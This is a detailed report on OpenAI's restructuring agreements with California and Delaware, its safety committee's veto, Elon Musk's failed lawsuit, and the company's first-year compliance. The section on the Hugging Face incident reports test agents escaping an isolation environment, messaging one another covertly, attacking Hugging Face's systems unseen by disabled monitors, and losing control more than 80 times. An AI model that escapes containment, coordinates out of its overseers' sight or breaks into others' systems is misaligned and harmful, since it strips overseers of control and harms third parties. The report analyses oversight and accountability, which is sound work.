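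The exception addresses much of the objection that Not For Private Gain raised in May, and it should be easier to enforce than the balancing rule. A shareholder with a large enough stake to sue could point to minutes in which the directors weighed lost revenue before releasing a risky model. Under the ordinary rule, the same minutes would help the directors by showing that they had considered everyone's interests. However, a certificate may not be able to suspend the balancing that Delaware's PBC statute requires, and no court appears to have ruled on this.

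The rule makes the mission the only consideration in safety decisions, but it does not put safety first. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so directors may accept some danger if they believe a release will do more good than harm. Jennings described the terms more strongly, telling Delaware Public Media that they "make safety and security the first interest of these organizations" (*Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*, 2025).

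Neither agreement defines "safety and security." Mowshowitz quotes the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which expects OpenAI to argue that pricing, partnerships, release dates and the allocation of computing power fall outside the term. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where a company might oppose a safety law because it would cost money.

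The text's definition of a safety issue includes all actions and decisions of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, so a release date becomes a safety issue if the committee takes it up. But the committee's authority is itself described in terms of safety and security, which makes the definition partly circular. In practice, a determined committee could apply the rule very broadly, while a passive one could let the company narrow it.

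### The safety committee's veto

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, so its members' duty is to the charity. Its chair, initially Kolter, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but the company must give the chair everything its board receives. Any other member may sit on both boards.

The committee oversees safety in the development and release of models. It can require "mitigation measures" and can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters that the deal gives the committee a "pretty active role," but that much would depend on who its members were and how active they chose to be.

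The memorandum is less clear about models that OpenAI has not released. The most severe step it names is stopping a release. A risky model can also do damage during training or internal use, and the memorandum does not expressly allow the committee to stop either. The committee's authority over development and the general term "mitigation measures" may be broad enough to cover both, but OpenAI could dispute that.

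Two unpublished documents might resolve the question. One is a September 15, 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board that set out the committee's authority. The other is a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, consistent with earlier practice. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI to release the resolution and the relevant contract terms. OpenAI must send California the contract and any major amendments, and must give notice before materially changing the committee's authority, but the state does not have to approve the change.

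OpenAI Group must provide, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board makes the final decision. A committee that wanted full-time experts to examine a model could ask for them under this term.

### Reports, notice and enforcement

OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, whereas Delaware law alone would require only a report to stockholders every two years. Senior executives must be available to meet California's attorney general quarterly, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The Delaware attorney general's office also monitors the company quarterly, according to Delaware Public Media.

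The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the mission in OpenAI Group's certificate
- an amendment that would end the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially weaken its Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The notice must contain all the important facts, and an incomplete notice does not count. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. But if the attorney general objects, the next step is to go to court, and twenty-one days is a short time to analyze a sale of a company this large and prepare a lawsuit.

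The memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It sets no penalty for a breach, so a judge would have to decide what to order. OpenAI can't withdraw on its own, because ending the agreement requires the written consent of both sides. But a future attorney general could give that consent without a public vote.

The Foundation, not OpenAI Group, made the agreement with California. Many of the promises concern the company's conduct, so the state's most direct contractual claim would be that the Foundation had failed to make its subsidiary comply. The state can also use its general authority over charities. Not For Private Gain interprets this authority as allowing the attorneys general to act if the Foundation's directors keep company directors who undermine the mission, or if the committee allows a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons.

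### How the rules would apply to one release

Suppose OpenAI Group expects a new model to earn $3 billion a year and also plans a free version for countries where few people can afford a subscription. Testers find that the model helps unskilled users break into poorly protected computers, but the risk is below the level at which OpenAI's policy would forbid a release.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they may consider |
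|---|---|---|
| Is the hacking risk acceptable? | OpenAI Group's board | Only the mission |
| Should the model have more safeguards, or be held back? | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Only the mission |
| Once the model is safe enough, should there be a free version? | OpenAI Group's board and managers | The mission, shareholders' returns and other affected interests |
| Should directors who ignored the risk lose their seats? | The Foundation's board | Its charitable duty |

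The hacking risk is plainly a security issue, so the company's directors must ignore the shareholders' portion of the $3 billion when they decide. They may still consider the benefits of the free version, because wider access is one way for AI to benefit humanity. If they conclude that the free version's value to millions of people outweighs the likely harm, they can approve the release without breaking the rule.

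The mission-only rule excludes the financial interests of *stockholders*, but a director could also argue that revenue should count because it would pay for research that serves the mission. OpenAI has relied on similar reasoning since 2019. Mowshowitz reads the terms as also stopping the committee from considering competitive pressure or market timing, but those words are not in California's memorandum. If a court accepted the director's argument, the rule would exclude much less than it appears to.

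The committee could still stop the release, even though the model had met OpenAI's own standard. The memorandum gives the company's board no right to overrule the committee.

Now suppose the committee approves the model with extra safeguards, which make it more expensive to run, and the company cancels the free version to protect its profits. Fewer people benefit, so the decision matters a great deal to the mission. But it raises no obvious safety issue, and the ordinary balancing rule lets the directors favor profit. The agreements protect the mission much better when a product might hurt people than when the company might keep the benefits for those who can pay.

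### Whether the states should have settled

Jennings told Delaware Public Media that she had wanted OpenAI's original mission to continue and its charity to have enough money to pursue it. In the Delaware Department of Justice's announcement, she added a third aim, that the nonprofit keep control of the business. She could reasonably claim progress on all three compared with the December plan. California Attorney General Bonta made a similar case in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), which cites concessions on the use of charitable assets, safety and staying in California.

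Both attorneys general said they would keep monitoring OpenAI. "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit," Jennings said. The agreements would make such a suit easier in some respects. Before October 2025, a state would have had to prove that OpenAI's directors had breached a broad duty to the mission, probably without access to much of what the directors knew. Now it can check whether OpenAI published a report or appointed a director by the deadline. Not For Private Gain accepted that the states might supervise OpenAI more closely in practice than before, even though the nonprofit they regulate has less authority over the business.

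Lovely thinks the states applied the wrong standard. Legal experts told him that OpenAI should have had to prove that the restructuring would advance its mission. The memorandum records no such finding. It relies on OpenAI's representations, including one that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. A fair price is a lower standard, because a charity can receive full value for an asset that its mission required it to keep. Lovely attributes the result to politics, noting that both attorneys general are elected and that OpenAI had become one of the most powerful organizations in the world.

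Other critics disagreed about how much the states had achieved. Not For Private Gain called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but also "a substantial improvement" on the first plan. Mowshowitz, who considered the financial terms a theft, thought the control terms were about as good as anyone could hope for once OpenAI had decided to become a PBC. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Lovely that the result was better than he had expected.

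Groups that had wanted an independent charity criticized the restructuring. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer group Public Citizen had already urged the states to reject a $100 billion stake for the nonprofit, arguing that OpenAI had operated as a for-profit business since at least November 2023. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, called the Foundation's control "illusory" because no one had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the company. That overlooks the board's dismissal of Altman, although he was reinstated and most of the directors who dismissed him left. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in the shared boards and feared that other start-ups would copy OpenAI to avoid taxes.

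Lovely had suggested something close to what these groups wanted, a fully independent nonprofit with about $150 billion that would lobby for binding limits on advanced AI. This nonprofit could have pressed for rules that applied to every developer, whereas the Foundation's veto covers only OpenAI. But it would have depended on governments to act, and until they did, nobody outside OpenAI's business could have halted a release. The states kept the power to halt releases in the Foundation, but left most of that power with directors who also run the company.

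## Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's founding mission

While the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing OpenAI's plans, Elon Musk, one of its founders, was trying to enforce its mission in court. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court in California, arguing that they had turned a charity he had funded into a business. The case went to trial in April 2026, and Musk lost because he had sued too late.

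### The claims that reached trial

Musk's case was much larger before it went to trial. By November 2024, he and two other plaintiffs, his company xAI and the former OpenAI director Shivon Zilis, were making 26 claims, many of them about competition. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers split the case into two phases. Fortune (2026) reported that by the eve of the first trial, Musk's allegations focused on breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

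Musk's first claim was that Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation had broken the terms on which he gave his money. His second was that they and OpenAI Group had unfairly kept benefits obtained at his expense. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* lists a third claim, against Microsoft alone, for aiding the breach of trust. This claim required Musk to show that Microsoft actually knew of the breach and gave substantial help.

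A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a specific charitable purpose. Musk had to prove that he had made such a gift and that OpenAI had departed from its purpose. A gift to a charity's general funds is not enough. Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that a donation to a hospital for research on a particular disease creates a trust, but a donation to the hospital generally does not, according to Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026).

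Musk said he gave OpenAI money on two conditions, that it be open source and that it remain a nonprofit, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). A judge can assess whether OpenAI met those conditions much more easily than whether AGI benefits all of humanity. But the conditions were also firmer than the qualified commitment to open source in OpenAI's first purpose clause. Musk was trying to enforce the terms of his own gift, so a victory would have settled little about the broader mission.

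### Whether a donor can sue

OpenAI (2025) argued before trial that Musk lacked standing and had no trust to enforce. Until 1964, only the attorney general had standing to enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's supreme court then allowed suits by other people with a "sufficient special interest," partly because leaving all enforcement to one office was impractical. In 2005, a California appeals court let a donor sue UCLA for failing to appoint a qualified person to a professorship in heart and chest surgery. The American Law Institute's influential summary of trust law, which once excluded donors, now lists the creator of a trust among those who may sue.

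Gonzalez Rogers followed these authorities and held that Musk could sue as a donor. OpenAI also argued that because Musk had donated through intermediaries, mostly donor-advised funds, he had given up any legal interest in how it spent the money. A donor to such a fund gives up ownership of the money but can recommend which charities receive it. The judge disagreed with OpenAI because Musk had recommended it and the funds had paid it. She wrote that a contrary rule would leave many charitable trusts with much less enforcement.

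Her rulings did not allow everyone who cared about OpenAI's mission to sue. In March 2025 she dismissed a separate claim that OpenAI's directors had done business with companies in which they had a financial interest, because Musk and Zilis no longer held any position at OpenAI that would have let them bring it and the attorney general had not answered their request for authorization. A ChatGPT user, or a donor who gave without conditions, would have had even weaker grounds to sue than Musk. OpenAI now raises its money mainly from investors, so it has few new donors who could bring a case like his.

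### How strong the trust claim was

Musk had asked Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit while the case continued. He relied mainly on emails, because no contract or gift document set out his terms. In 2015 Altman described plans for a nonprofit "for the good of the world," and Musk replied, "Agree on all." Two years later, Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless his co-founders committed to keeping it a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about that structure. OpenAI responded with evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit.

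In *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Gonzalez Rogers called Musk's chance of proving a trust "a toss-up," which was not enough for an injunction because he had to show that he would probably win. But she wrote that if a trust existed, preventing a breach would serve the public interest, and that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion causes "significant and irreparable harm." Musk had weakened his position a few weeks earlier by offering $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. In NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), Joseph Grundfest of Stanford thought the judge saw a possible "serious flaw" in the conversion plan but wanted more evidence.

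Two months later, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. In her ruling, Gonzalez Rogers had offered an early trial on the trust claim, which gave OpenAI one more reason to drop the plan. The public evidence does not show how much the lawsuit contributed.

Musk's lawyers then obtained stronger evidence from OpenAI's and Microsoft's files. In November 2017, after Altman and Brockman had assured Musk they would keep the nonprofit, Brockman wrote privately that he did not want to say they were committed to it. If they became a for-profit three months later, he wrote, "then it was a lie." He also wrote that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from him." A few months later, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine they had funded open research so that OpenAI could build a "closed,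 for profit thing on its back."

In her January 2026 order, Gonzalez Rogers decided that the dispute over Musk's conditions needed a trial. She also rejected the idea that a donor must ask for something beyond the charity's existing mission to create a trust. She noted that a gift to a research hospital "to support medical research" can create one even though the hospital already does such research. By the same reasoning, a donor who funds open-source research at a nonprofit AI laboratory could hold the laboratory to that purpose. A gift to help the laboratory benefit humanity would look more like a general gift to the hospital.

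### The trial

The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026, and lasted three weeks. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. He focused on insiders' gains and on Microsoft's $10 billion investment of January 2023, which expanded the company's rights to OpenAI's technology. Brockman testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion.

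OpenAI's lawyers denied that the company had promised to remain a nonprofit forever. Sarah Eddy, one of its lawyers, argued that Musk had given his money without conditions. The lawyers also pointed out that the Foundation's stake in the business was worth about $200 billion, which made the Foundation one of the world's richest charities. That would be a good answer to a claim that the charity had lost money, but not to Musk's claim if he had proved that he attached conditions to his money, because those conditions did not depend on how rich the charity became.

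The jurors heard little about whether OpenAI's technology was safe because Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly kept out evidence on the subject, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). She said a federal court might one day hold a trial over AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial." She also found it ironic that Musk was complaining about the risks of a for-profit OpenAI while building a for-profit competitor.

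Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the Foundation, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

The nine jurors were advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected their conclusions. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) reports that their verdict form had eight questions, beginning with the time limits on Musk's claims. They started deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on May 18 and had a verdict by 10:23. The judge was already hearing evidence on remedies from an expert who traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) recounts that the clerk interrupted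 the expert an hour into his testimony.

The jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought both claims too late, so they skipped the remaining questions, as the verdict form instructed. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as the court's own, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and dismissed the claims from the bench. She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft, which the jurors had not reached.

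### When the clock started

Musk had three years to bring the trust claim and two to bring the claim for unjust enrichment. Each period starts when a plaintiff discovers the wrong or has reason to discover it. Because Musk sued on August 5, 2024, his trust claim was late if he knew or should have known of the wrong before August 5, 2021. The cutoff for unjust enrichment was August 5, 2022. He did not sue Microsoft until November 14, 2024, so the cutoff for that claim, which had a three-year limit, was November 14, 2021.

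The table shows when the time for suing OpenAI over the trust would have run out if each event had started the clock.

| Event | Date | Last month to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Altman sends Musk draft terms for a for-profit company | August 2018 | August 2021 |
| OpenAI announces the capped-profit company | March 2019 | March 2022 |
| Microsoft announces its $1 billion investment | July 2019 | July 2022 |
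| Musk writes that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" | September 2020 | September 2023 |
| Microsoft invests another $2 billion | March 2021 | March 2024 |
| Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion | January 2023 | January 2026 |

Only the last event would have made the August 2024 lawsuit timely. Molo called the 2023 deal a "horse of a different color," and its terms lend that claim some support. The earlier deals had limited Microsoft's returns to $20 billion and $12 billion. The new limit began at $60 billion and rose by 20 percent a year from January 2025, a rate that would double it in about four years.

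Musk also argued that OpenAI had told him too little. In March 2019 Altman wrote to him that investors "should never expect a profit." But OpenAI had set the total cap above $250 billion, and it moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap or the extent of the transfer.

Musk's public comment of September 2020 was harder to explain. Microsoft's lawyer returned to it repeatedly, because a donor who thinks a company has captured his charity has an obvious reason to investigate. The jurors only had to answer yes or no, so their verdict does not identify which event started the limitations period. Gonzalez Rogers said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the verdict.

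### Whether a quiet breach becomes safe with time

Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and that the result created "a precedent to loot charities," according to Law360. He objected that people who quietly depart from a charity's purpose can escape liability if nobody sues for a few years. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, called the decision substantive. According to OpenAI, Musk had known of and supported a for-profit arm, left when his co-founders refused him control, and sued only after starting xAI in 2023 to compete with them. Savitt said Musk had held back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor.

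If OpenAI had hidden the whole change, the limitations period would not have started until Musk had reason to discover it. His objection to the time limit is stronger when a charity changes gradually and discloses part of each step. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that investors' returns were capped and that a charity's board still controlled the company. By waiting for stronger evidence, he risked a finding that the earlier steps had given him enough warning. Donors to other AI nonprofits face the same difficulty, since a laboratory can move from open research to a commercial business over several years without a single decisive break.

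California's attorney general has more time to sue, because state law allows the office ten years to bring cases over charitable assets. But the longer deadline helps only if the attorney general wants to bring a case, and the office chose to settle in October 2025.

Savitt's point about competition helps explain why Musk sued, but it does not bear on whether OpenAI broke a promise. Any money recovered would have gone to the Foundation, and the case was expensive. Expert witnesses charged between $1,375 and $5,000 an hour, according to Piedmont Exedra. A donor with no other interest in the outcome would have had little reason to spend so much. Musk also had a commercial reason to sue, which made his concern for the charity easier to attack. OpenAI also argued that his own conduct, including efforts to hire its employees for a rival business, should bar his claims.

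### What the verdict left undecided

The jurors did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or whether OpenAI had been faithful to its mission. After the verdict, Savitt told reporters that OpenAI was a "mission-driven organization" and that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts." The verdict supports neither Savitt's account nor Musk's statement that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity.

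The rulings on donor standing are useful to future plaintiffs, but they do not bind other courts. If Musk appeals, OpenAI can ask the appeals court to reject those rulings.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that Gonzalez Rogers had suggested Musk would struggle on appeal, because when the time limit for suing expired is a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings supported by substantial evidence. Musk would have a better chance if he showed a legal error, such as a wrong jury instruction about when the time limit starts to run.

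Gonzalez Rogers told the parties that she would follow her oral dismissal with a brief written ruling. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* on May 26, 2026, that Musk's lawyers were preparing for the appeal and a possible second phase of the case, which would cover the antitrust, unfair competition and false advertising claims, along with OpenAI's counterclaims. A second phase could delay the appeal, since federal appeals courts usually wait until the trial court has resolved every claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them.

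## OpenAI's first year under its agreements with the states

Musk's defeat left the restructuring agreements with California and Delaware as the main legal protection for OpenAI's mission. His trial also produced the best public evidence that the agreements have some effect. On May 12, 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models." He said it had also held up models on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review. The committee had met no pushback, he said, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain cites.

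A delay can lose an AI company sales and let its rivals catch up, so a committee with a duty only to the mission seems to have changed what OpenAI did. Not For Private Gain could not find out when or why the committee stepped in, so the cost of the delays is hard to judge. Some of them may have come before the agreements, since the nonprofit's board had already defined the committee's authority in September 2024. The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's power, or that the committee has never asked for anything very expensive.

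Kolter's testimony still counts against the most pessimistic view of such arrangements. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that they resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest." That conclusion is too broad if even one of the delays cost OpenAI a significant amount of money.

### The Hugging Face incident

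In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment designed to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate with one another, and around 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21 and later called it a potential loss-of-control "warning shot."

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. According to Not For Private Gain's timeline, a team noticed in May that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. On June 27, responders connected suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required." Agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI's automated monitors did not run on these tests, and the company learned that its models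 were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had reported the attack.

At each of these points, someone at OpenAI made a decision about safety and security, the one subject on which OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission. A company racing to release its next model would have had a much stronger reason to hurry back to testing than one that cared only about whether AGI benefits humanity. But nobody has published evidence that money or competition drove these decisions. The staff may have misjudged the danger, and an honest misjudgment would not break the rule.

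The rule applies to directors, but engineers and managers may have made all these decisions without telling the board. In that case, the directors did not put profit ahead of the mission, because they never considered the matter. Delaware law separately requires directors to make a good-faith effort to learn about serious risks to their company, but courts rarely find that a board has failed to do so.

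The incident also showed why it matters that California's memorandum does not clearly let the committee halt work on unreleased models. The committee could have carefully reviewed every finished product without seeing the tests that went wrong.

Not For Private Gain did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. Afterward, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation. That is an appropriate role for the committee, but if its members had received warnings in May or June, they would be supervising an inquiry into their own conduct.

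### Pauses and new safeguards

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was slowing its training of new models. It now required its strictest security for work on Astra, an unreleased model, because Astra might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. Some of that work already met the new standard, but OpenAI paused a significant part of the work until that part met it too. The company restarted its largest training run on August 28.

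The pause held up one of OpenAI's most important products, so it was probably expensive. But it is weaker evidence than Kolter's delays that the mission constrains the company. OpenAI had just suffered a public embarrassment and Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement, so a company with no mission might have done the same.

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, should have made much of this improvisation unnecessary. OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model reached a "critical" level of capability, and would then set out the safeguards such a model needed. It classed Astra as critical in cybersecurity without making that update. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had last revised the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, and that the framework still did not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

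In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with EU rules and with SB 53, a California law on AI safety. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Not For Private Gain found that this second framework lacks some of the first one's promises, including the promise to stop developing a model that reaches critical capability. Those promises remain in the first document, which OpenAI can rewrite and which does not carry the SB 53 penalties. The second framework also applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases to outsiders, so it would have done little to address a failure in internal testing.

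On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The program's protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of findings. The assessors could give the committee expertise that its part-time members lack, if their findings reach it. But OpenAI set up the program voluntarily, and the restructuring agreements do not require OpenAI to continue it.

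### How critics rated OpenAI's compliance

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain published the most detailed public review of the agreements. Its authors work at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, two groups that had campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan. They rated OpenAI on 20 terms, using its announcements, news reports and the trial transcript. They had no access to board minutes or the private contracts between the Foundation and the company.

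| Rating | Number | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; the Foundation's control through Class N shares; identical missions; publication of the Charter; the committee's power to require safety measures |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Foundation directors' duties; charitable assets in California; Foundation approval of major changes; the committee's status; its chair's access; meetings with the attorneys general; notice of major changes; training for shared directors |
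| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Uncertain | 1 | Governance policies and independent board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only on the Foundation's board; the annual mission report |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule; resources for the Foundation; an independent majority on OpenAI Group's board |

OpenAI got a favorable rating on 13 of the 20 terms, but this is a poor measure of how much the agreements changed the company. It could satisfy four of the five "compliant" terms by leaving things as they were: it did not move, rewrite its mission, take down the Charter or take away the Foundation's shares. The eight "presumed" ratings mostly mean that no sign of a breach was found.

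The authors' three doubts are not findings of a breach either. The agreements require OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation to contain the mission-only rule, and it does. They marked OpenAI down on this rule because the Hugging Face incident made them question whether the directors follow it. That is a fair question, but it concerns the directors' compliance with the certificate more than OpenAI's compliance with the states' terms.

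The doubt about resources is better founded. The Foundation had hired people to make grants, but the authors found no evidence of any staff assigned to oversee the company, and the Foundation had no chief executive. At the trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit employed anyone to research AI safety. He replied that OpenAI Group "does AI research and ensures safety," while the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization." He may only have meant that the Foundation does not run a laboratory, but "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a body whose committee can stop the company from releasing a model. The agreements let the Foundation demand whatever staff it reasonably needs, so if it has no oversight staff, the reason may be that its directors never asked for any.

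The rating on independence depends on which directors count as independent. OpenAI Group had nine directors in September, and only Sam Altman worked for the company. Not For Private Gain identified commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for Altman and five other directors. Those five include David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, who joined both boards in July. Both banks are OpenAI customers. The agreements require a majority of directors to be independent, which means at least five of the nine. OpenAI Group would fail this requirement if at least four of the five directors with ties, not counting Altman, did not qualify. But its own board decides which directors qualify, and it can reasonably say that a bank's chief executive is not dependent on OpenAI just because the bank buys ChatGPT subscriptions.

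### A second outside director

On September 9, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a specialist in AI safety, to its board but not the company's. This settled one of the two ratings that Not For Private Gain had left open. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the restructuring published in October 2026, gives OpenAI credit for meeting the minimum requirement but calls the appointment "last minute" and more like a public relations move. "Last minute" is unfair, since the deadline was still about seven weeks away. The suspicion about motive is harder to dismiss, because the appointment came during the uproar over Hugging Face.

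Christiano's arrival may do more to improve the questions the Foundation's board asks than to change how it votes. He knows the technical subject, and as a Foundation director he has no competing duty to OpenAI Group's shareholders. But he and Kolter are only two of 11 Foundation directors. To dismiss the company's directors, they would need a majority of six, so they would have to persuade at least four people who sit on both boards.

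*OpenAI Report Card* also lists business deals that could divide directors' loyalties. About two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which has discussed selling power to OpenAI. Such deals can be lawful if directors without a stake approve them on fair terms. They matter for the mission because someone who owns part of a supplier may profit from faster growth even when caution would serve the public better.

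The report card is less reliable on safety. It says OpenAI dropped safety from its mission during the restructuring, but OpenAI made that deletion only in a tax return. It also criticizes OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams "since then," but later says the closures took place over roughly two years, so some must have come before the agreements.

### The Foundation's money

The restructuring has clearly changed the Foundation's wealth. At the end of 2025, its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, including about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), citing a tax filing obtained by The New York Times, reports that these holdings made it the largest US charity by assets, ahead of the Gates Foundation.

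The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. That is roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year, though it had owned the new shares for only two months. In March 2026, it announced it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December, according to IT之家, it had approved $1 billion in grants within eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. Its website lists three initial programs: life sciences and curing diseases, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy.

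Not For Private Gain called the pace slow, especially for a charity whose leaders expect AGI soon. The law requires a private foundation to spend about 5% of its assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt from that rule, but 5% of its $167 billion would be about $8.4 billion. Spending that much would be difficult while nearly all its wealth is in shares of an unlisted company. It would have to sell some of them, which would also reduce its voting power.

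The group also worried that the Foundation might pay for things that benefit the company. In June, the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to have contributed from their businesses. OpenAI had also proposed that AI companies give the federal government 5% of their equity, but did not say whether its 5% would come from new shares or from existing ones, such as the Foundation's. If it came from the Foundation, a charity would be giving up equity to improve a company's relations with the government, and the other shareholders would give up nothing.

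### The missing mission report

OpenAI Group's first annual report on its progress toward the mission was due around late October 2026, a year after the restructuring closed. OpenAI had not published it by September, when Not For Private Gain completed its review. Neither EconoTimes nor IT之家 mentioned a mission report when they covered the Foundation's finances in December, but they could have overlooked it. If OpenAI has not published one, it has probably missed the deadline, unless the states agreed to a later date.

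Not For Private Gain wanted the report to cover eight subjects, including when the committee had used its powers, what staff it had, what it knew before the Hugging Face attack and whether it had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI could publish a report that answered none of these questions and still comply. As Ebrahim (2026) points out, the board of a public benefit corporation decides what to report about its own performance.

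### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, the California attorney general who had approved the restructuring in 2025, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in the Superior Court in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. Bonta blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability." OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

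Bonta brought that accusation under two general laws, not as a charge that OpenAI put profit ahead of its mission, though it closely resembles one. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and the law of public nuisance covers conduct that endangers or obstructs the community at large. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, lists no claim based on the October 2025 agreement, the Charter or charity law. Bonta does not mention any of them in the complaint's introduction either, where he treats the Foundation and the company together as "a leading artificial intelligence business" with the same responsibilities as any other.

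The general laws on nuisance and deception are easier for Bonta to use. To show that directors broke the mission-only rule, he would need evidence of what they considered, and he complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages. He would also have to argue over what "safety and security" means and whether the rule covers decisions that never reached the board. A nuisance claim depends mainly on the danger to other people, and a deception claim on whether OpenAI's statements were misleading. OpenAI had publicly made specific assurances about monitoring and secure test environments, and a court can compare those with what happened more easily than it could a promise to benefit humanity.

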